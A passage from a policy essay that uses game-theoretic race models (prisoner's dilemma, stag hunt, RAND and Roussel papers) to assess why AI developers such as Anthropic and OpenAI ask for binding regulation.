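Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies wanted to win over investors before their public offerings and prepare for a change in the political climate after the midterms. He also expected their reputation for safety to keep money away from smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction drew attention away from present harms such as surveillance, military use and hacking. She has a point about military use, which the companies'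 proposals hardly mention, but her argument is weaker on hacking, which OpenAI's September list of duties did address.

Conrad Stosz, a former head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complained that the companies were promising to set their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight from the center. Stosz now works for Transluce, one of the organizations that might do the evaluating. His complaint fits the September pledges well, but OpenAI's June blueprint had asked for mandatory testing by the center. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, thinks the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that has built up, so that nothing useful comes of it.

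In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed to the company's recent training pause and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Anthropic's reply is somewhat persuasive, since it supported SB 53 more than a year before its shares went on sale. The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop some work, but people also use the idea that safety starts with the companies to argue against regulation.

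Everyone interviewed was inferring motives from outside. But their theory about investors makes a prediction about timing that we can check against the share offerings.

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026), and began trading on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. OpenAI filed in June and had planned to go public in 2026, but now expects to do so in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, quotes Altman saying on 15 September that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public".

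Amodei published his most demanding proposal eleven days after Anthropic's listing. This was too late to raise the offer price, though legal limits on what a company may say during a share sale may have delayed the essay. It is also doubtful that investors would pay more for a company whose chief executive wants officials to be able to stop its training runs. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell in October and November, first after a briefing on the company's finances and again after a sharp drop in technology shares. It does not link either fall to safety, though the prospectus did warn that AI might advance faster than oversight.

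An imminent listing is a poor explanation for OpenAI's call for mandatory rules, because six days later Altman said it was a bad time to go public. But the company was also seeking $30 billion from private investors that month, a target it had cut to $20 billion by December. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue in November was almost 20% below its forecast for the quarter. A company in that position is nearly always about to raise money, so whatever it says about regulation will come shortly before some sale of shares, and the timing proves little.

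### When a request is no longer cheap talk

A general call for regulation commits a company to almost nothing, because it can reject every actual bill as the wrong one. Publishing specific proposals makes that harder. Anthropic's June framework contains numerical thresholds, so anyone can compare a bill with it and ask why the company isn't supporting that bill. Endorsing a specific bill while the vote is still in doubt is a stronger commitment, because it makes the bill more likely to become law, which would hurt a developer that doesn't want it.

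Money spent on passing the law counts for the same reason. Each percentage point that a donation adds to the law's chance of passing raises the willing developer's expected payoff in the earlier table by 0.015 and lowers the unwilling developer's by the same amount, before subtracting the donation itself. A company can still spend heavily to pass a weak law, so it matters who the money helps and what they have promised to do.

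A developer can also accept the duties it wants for everyone before its rivals have to. Anthropic's embedded evaluators and its 14-day wait are small examples. Such acts are better evidence that a company takes the danger seriously than that it wants an enforcer, because a company might also restrain itself to show that no law is necessary. They are stronger evidence that it wants an enforcer when it also asks for a law that would stop it from dropping those duties later.

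Congress may soon provide a better test than any of these. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan may go ahead with her version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican co-sponsor. Her version would let stricter state laws stand and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that improves itself. A company that wanted federal law mainly to avoid stricter state laws would lose its reason to support the bill, while one that wanted every rival under the same duties would still have a reason to support it.

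## Asking for rules without knowing which game holds

A developer that asks for binding rules may not know whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would gain by racing while the others hold back, or a stag hunt, where it wouldn't. The answer depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the winner of the race would keep, and nobody has measured either. Promises and inspection might hold developers back in a stag hunt but won't in a prisoner's dilemma. A binding rule could work in both, so a developer might ask for one as insurance even if it thinks it is probably in a stag hunt.

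### When the insurance is worth its cost

Let p be the chance, in the developer's opinion, that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and let a be the chance that reassurance works if the game is a stag hunt. Without a rule, the developers reach joint restraint only if they are in a stag hunt and reassurance works, which has a chance of (1 − p)a. Otherwise they all race. The developer therefore expects P + (R − P)(1 − p)a without a rule and R − k with one that secures restraint. It wants the rule if

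k < (R − P)(1 − (1 − p)a).

In the earlier tables, R − P is 2. If p is 0.2 and a is 0.8, the chance of restraint without a rule is 64%, and the limit on k is 0.72. This developer thinks a stag hunt is four times as likely as a prisoner's dilemma and that reassurance would probably work, yet it would give up more than a third of the gain from cooperation to have a law.

| Chance of a prisoner's dilemma (p) | Limit on k if a = 0.5 | If a = 0.8 | If a = 0.95 | If a = 1 |
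|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Two doubts can together justify asking for a rule even when neither would alone. Suppose k is 0.5, and a developer gives reassurance an 80% chance of working and sees a 20% chance that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It will ask for the rule. It wouldn't ask if it were sure the game was a stag hunt, because its limit would then be 0.4, or if it trusted reassurance completely.

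The limit is higher if failed reassurance is worse than joint racing. A developer that believes a false promise gets 0 until it finds out. If half of all failures ended that way, the average payoff after a failure would be 1 instead of 2, and the limit would rise from 0.72 to 1.08.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that the danger is so small that joint racing is the best result and the rule does harm. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can each expect 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. A rule requiring safety would lower each player's expected score by 5.6 points if the risk of disaster was 5% and raise it by 31.8 if the risk was 60%. A player who thought the two risks equally likely would want the rule.

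A developer could also try reassurance first and ask for a law only if that failed. With p = 0.2, a = 0.8 and k = 0.5, it should do so unless more than about 59% of the stakes would be gone by the time a law arrived. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a reason to expect a long delay. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

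People disagree about how high *a* should be. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* is fairly hopeful, and proposes that AI companies inspect each other as American nuclear operators do. The operators founded an institute for this in December 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Public support for nuclear energy had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, so the whole industry suffered for one plant's failure. But the article concedes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms and that nuclear plants are harder to hide than model weights. The nuclear inspectors also have a regulator behind them, so their success is weak evidence that a scheme with no law behind it would work.

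Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, is much less hopeful in *Slippery slop*. She recalls that Meta began to set up its own oversight in about 2018 and that jury trials later revealed it had been concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She adds that laws on negligence, dangerous products and consumer protection already apply to AI companies. If courts enforce these laws vigorously, they will partly penalize racing, and a developer will gain less from a new rule.

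### Laws that fail, stop at the border or cost too much

If Congress rejects a bill, the developer never incurs k, so the chance of rejection makes lobbying less worthwhile but doesn't change the limit. A law that passes but fails to secure restraint is worse, because the developer still incurs k. If the law has a 50% chance of working and the developers can still fall back on reassurance, the limit drops from 0.72 to 0.36. If they have neglected reassurance while waiting for the law and would race jointly if it failed, the law needs at least a 64% chance of working to be worth anything.

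A hedging developer therefore has good reason to support voluntary arrangements while it asks for a law. As InfoCom reports, Amodei called for binding rules in November and also welcomed voluntary initiatives such as the White House accord.

A law that binds only domestic developers can leave them exposed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foreign rival will race whatever happens. If it does, a developer held back by the law would get 0, while one free to respond would race and get 2. This risk lowers the limit from 0.72 to 0.45, and the limit reaches zero when the chance of a foreign racer is about 26%. If export controls raised S from 0 to 1.5, the limit at a 10% chance would be 0.60 and would stay above zero until the chance reached 59%. So a developer could consistently ask for both strict rules at home and export controls, as Amodei does. A clause that let the government lift the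 restrictions if a foreign developer made a breakthrough would offer similar protection.

The size of the foreign threat is also uncertain. InfoCom notes that President Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up. But in the RAND report on the race to artificial general intelligence, Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models.

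A badly drafted law may cost far more than expected. If a law has a 70% chance of costing a developer 0.3 and a 30% chance of costing it 2, perhaps by requiring a separate assessment of every small model, the expected cost is 0.81, which is above the limit of 0.72. The developer would therefore oppose the law, though it might support a version that reliably cost 0.3.

Starting with a mild law can be sensible for the same reason. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January Amodei still described transparency legislation as "the right place to start". A disclosure law has a low k, and the evidence it produces may help a developer decide whether it needs a stricter law.

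### RAND's condition for racing

Formal models of AI races show why a developer might have trouble telling which game it is in. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and gives less priority to reducing risk.

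The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

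The left-hand side is what a country gains by improving its chance of being first. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left-hand side equals 2. Which game the countries are playing then depends on whether c is above or below 2.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerating against restraint (T) | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 5 | 3 |
| Restraint against acceleration (S) | 3 | 1 |
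| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

In the stag hunt, the assurance threshold is the left-hand side divided by c. It is two-thirds when c is 3 and one-fifth when c is 10, but it never reaches zero. However great the danger, a country will accelerate if it is certain its rival will, because the second country to accelerate adds nothing to the shared cost. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the example, restraint would become the better reply to acceleration if the second country added more than 2 to the cost.

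The model also assumes that the countries are identical, that they choose once and at the same time, and that exactly one of them will build AGI. Because it assumes they have the same information and judge the benefits and risks in the same way, it can't represent disagreement about c, which is probably common among AI developers.

In another version, the countries keep investing and earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 1 and a country whose rival restrains itself earns 0.5 more per round by also restraining itself than by accelerating. Joint restraint is then stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below one-third. The prisoner's dilemma can therefore return because AGI is getting closer, even if nobody's opinion of the danger has changed.

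*Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026), a column in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, argues that accelerating is the dominant strategy for AI companies however strongly their executives believe in the risks. Its main reason is that a company that brakes alone loses customers, talent and capital, but this is equally true in a stag hunt. In the RAND model, racing is no longer dominant when belief in the risks is strong enough, because c then exceeds the gain from racing alone.

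### Roussel and colleagues' condition for racing

The philosopher Edward Roussel and six co-authors put the boundary in a different place in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, and the winner takes everything when W = 1.

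The risk depends on who wins. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if it paused, there is none. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, but less so when there is more uncertainty, σ, about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equally capable states, with the settings used here, racing is better whatever the other does if

C < W(1 − e^(−r/σ))/(2r) − 1,

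where r is the risk from racing, 0.15 in the paper. At a second, higher value of C, pausing becomes better whatever the other state does. Between the two values, the game is a stag hunt. The following figures come from applying the paper's formulas to equally capable states.

| Risk from racing (r) | Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Racing dominates if C is below | Pausing dominates if C is above |
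|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 15% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Two people can agree that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good and still disagree about the game. If one thinks racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, it is a stag hunt. If the other thinks the chance is 5%, it is a prisoner's dilemma. (A lower risk also means a smaller speed advantage in this model.)

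A player can also use the table to get a value for p. Suppose the player accepts the settings in the first row but thinks C is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 4. The chance that C is below 1.6 is then 20%, the same as in the hedging example.

The 15% figure is based on surveys in which many AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. These surveys provide little evidence about how much safer a pause would be. The name "pause" is slightly misleading, because a state that pauses still wins the race 18% of the time against an equally capable rival that doesn't. Its policy is more like careful development than a complete stop.

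Other games are possible when one state is well ahead. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader prefers to pause even if its rival races, since it would still win about 81% of the time. But the laggard prefers to race unless C is above about 3.9. If the same were true of companies, the leader would have a reason to want a law even though it would pause without penalties or reassurance.

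### From states to companies

The players in both papers are states, and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies work. A state that loses control of a superintelligence may lose its whole population, but a company that cares only about profit can't lose more than its own value, which makes C zero on Roussel and colleagues' scale. With the settings in the first row, such a company would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and it would be in a stag hunt only if losing the race safely was worth at least 61% as much as winning it. Fudenberg and Koh can get a stag hunt from profits alone because both firms in their model keep earning while they hold back.

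So which game holds may depend on how much a company's leaders care about anything besides the company's value, including their own lives. Even if they know their own priorities, they may not know whether future executives, investors or rivals will share them. Companies can hedge against this uncertainty by asking a government to bind them and their rivals, which states can't do because there is no world government.

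### As a developer's view of the risk changes

*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is a blog post based on the Roussel paper. It argues that fear of losing control has been rising among researchers, politicians and the public but has not yet crossed the threshold for a pause, since investment and political rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect to benefit from racing. Even above that threshold, a lack of trust or verification could prevent a pause.

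The blog post's evidence is mostly about opinion polls, open letters and government safety institutes. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and Exame notes that President Trump revoked one of the measures the post cites, Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

More recent evidence comes from inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from November that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but discoveries like this could change a developer's estimate of the danger.

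Greater fear can make a law less valuable to a developer. In the RAND example, the gain from joint restraint, R − P, equals c. At c = 1, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule is worth 1 before subtracting its downsides. At c = 3 and c = 6, they are in a stag hunt, where a rule helps only if reassurance fails. If reassurance has an 80% chance of working, the rule is worth 0.6 at c = 3 and 1.2 at c = 6. So as a developer becomes more worried, it could lose interest in a law once racing alone stops being tempting, then want one again as the loss from failed reassurance grows.

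This could explain why Anthropic asked for progressively stricter rules during 2026, moving from disclosure to a power over deployment and then over training. But the company could also have lost confidence in voluntary restraint, or decided that a strict law would now burden it less because regulators had a better idea of what to test.

A developer who was worried enough would stop without a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he believes AI can be built safely, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this would put Anthropic in the region where pausing dominates, which exists in Roussel and colleagues' model but not in the basic RAND model.

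The danger can also shrink. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says the risks of building AI depend largely on the choices of developers and societies, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If safety research reduced c from 3 to 1 in the RAND example, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone would be safe enough to be tempting. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite effect in their model, where faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less speed. A developer that isn't sure which effect will prevail has another reason to want a rule that works in either game.

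### An explanation that fits too much

The main objection to the hedging reading is that it can explain almost any request. For every k below 2, some values of p and a make the rule worth having. If a developer asks for a law that imposes a burden of 1.5 on it, we only have to suppose that it sees less than a 25% chance of restraint without one. If it later drops the request, we can suppose that it has become more trusting. If it opposes a particular bill, we can suppose that it thinks the bill is badly drafted.

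A company's conduct before the rule arrives is weak evidence of its motives, because a hedger may race until then. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while trying to lead the industry by example, and it sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Either a hedger or a company with purely commercial motives could do all of this.

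The hedging reading is easier to test with independent evidence of a developer's beliefs. Suppose its leaders tell their staff that inspection has a 95% chance of working in a stag hunt, yet support a law with a k of 1. For this to be hedging, they must put the chance of a prisoner's dilemma above 47%. If they also say they are almost certain that racing alone wouldn't leave them better off, hedging can't explain their support for the law.

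A hedger's demand for a law should also weaken as reassurance improves. With p = 0.2 and k = 0.5, a developer wants the law when a is 0.8 but not when a is 0.95. If years of reliable inspections did not weaken its demand, we should suspect that it was tempted to race alone or wanted the law for commercial reasons. Hedging would also be a less likely explanation if a developer insisted on duties that did nothing to slow frontier development, or refused a clause that would end the penalties once inspectors had good evidence that no developer gained by racing alone.

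OpenAI's requests may be a problem for this reading. In September it asked for mandatory rules. In November it asked for less, unless it assumed that the earlier request still stood. Yet it also complained in November that rivals' standards were unknown, which hardly suggests that it had become more trusting.

A developer could settle much of this by announcing in advance what evidence would make it withdraw its request for binding rules, such as three years of inspections that find no secret training run. Anthropic has described conditions under which it expects to pause, but that is different from saying when it would no longer want a law.
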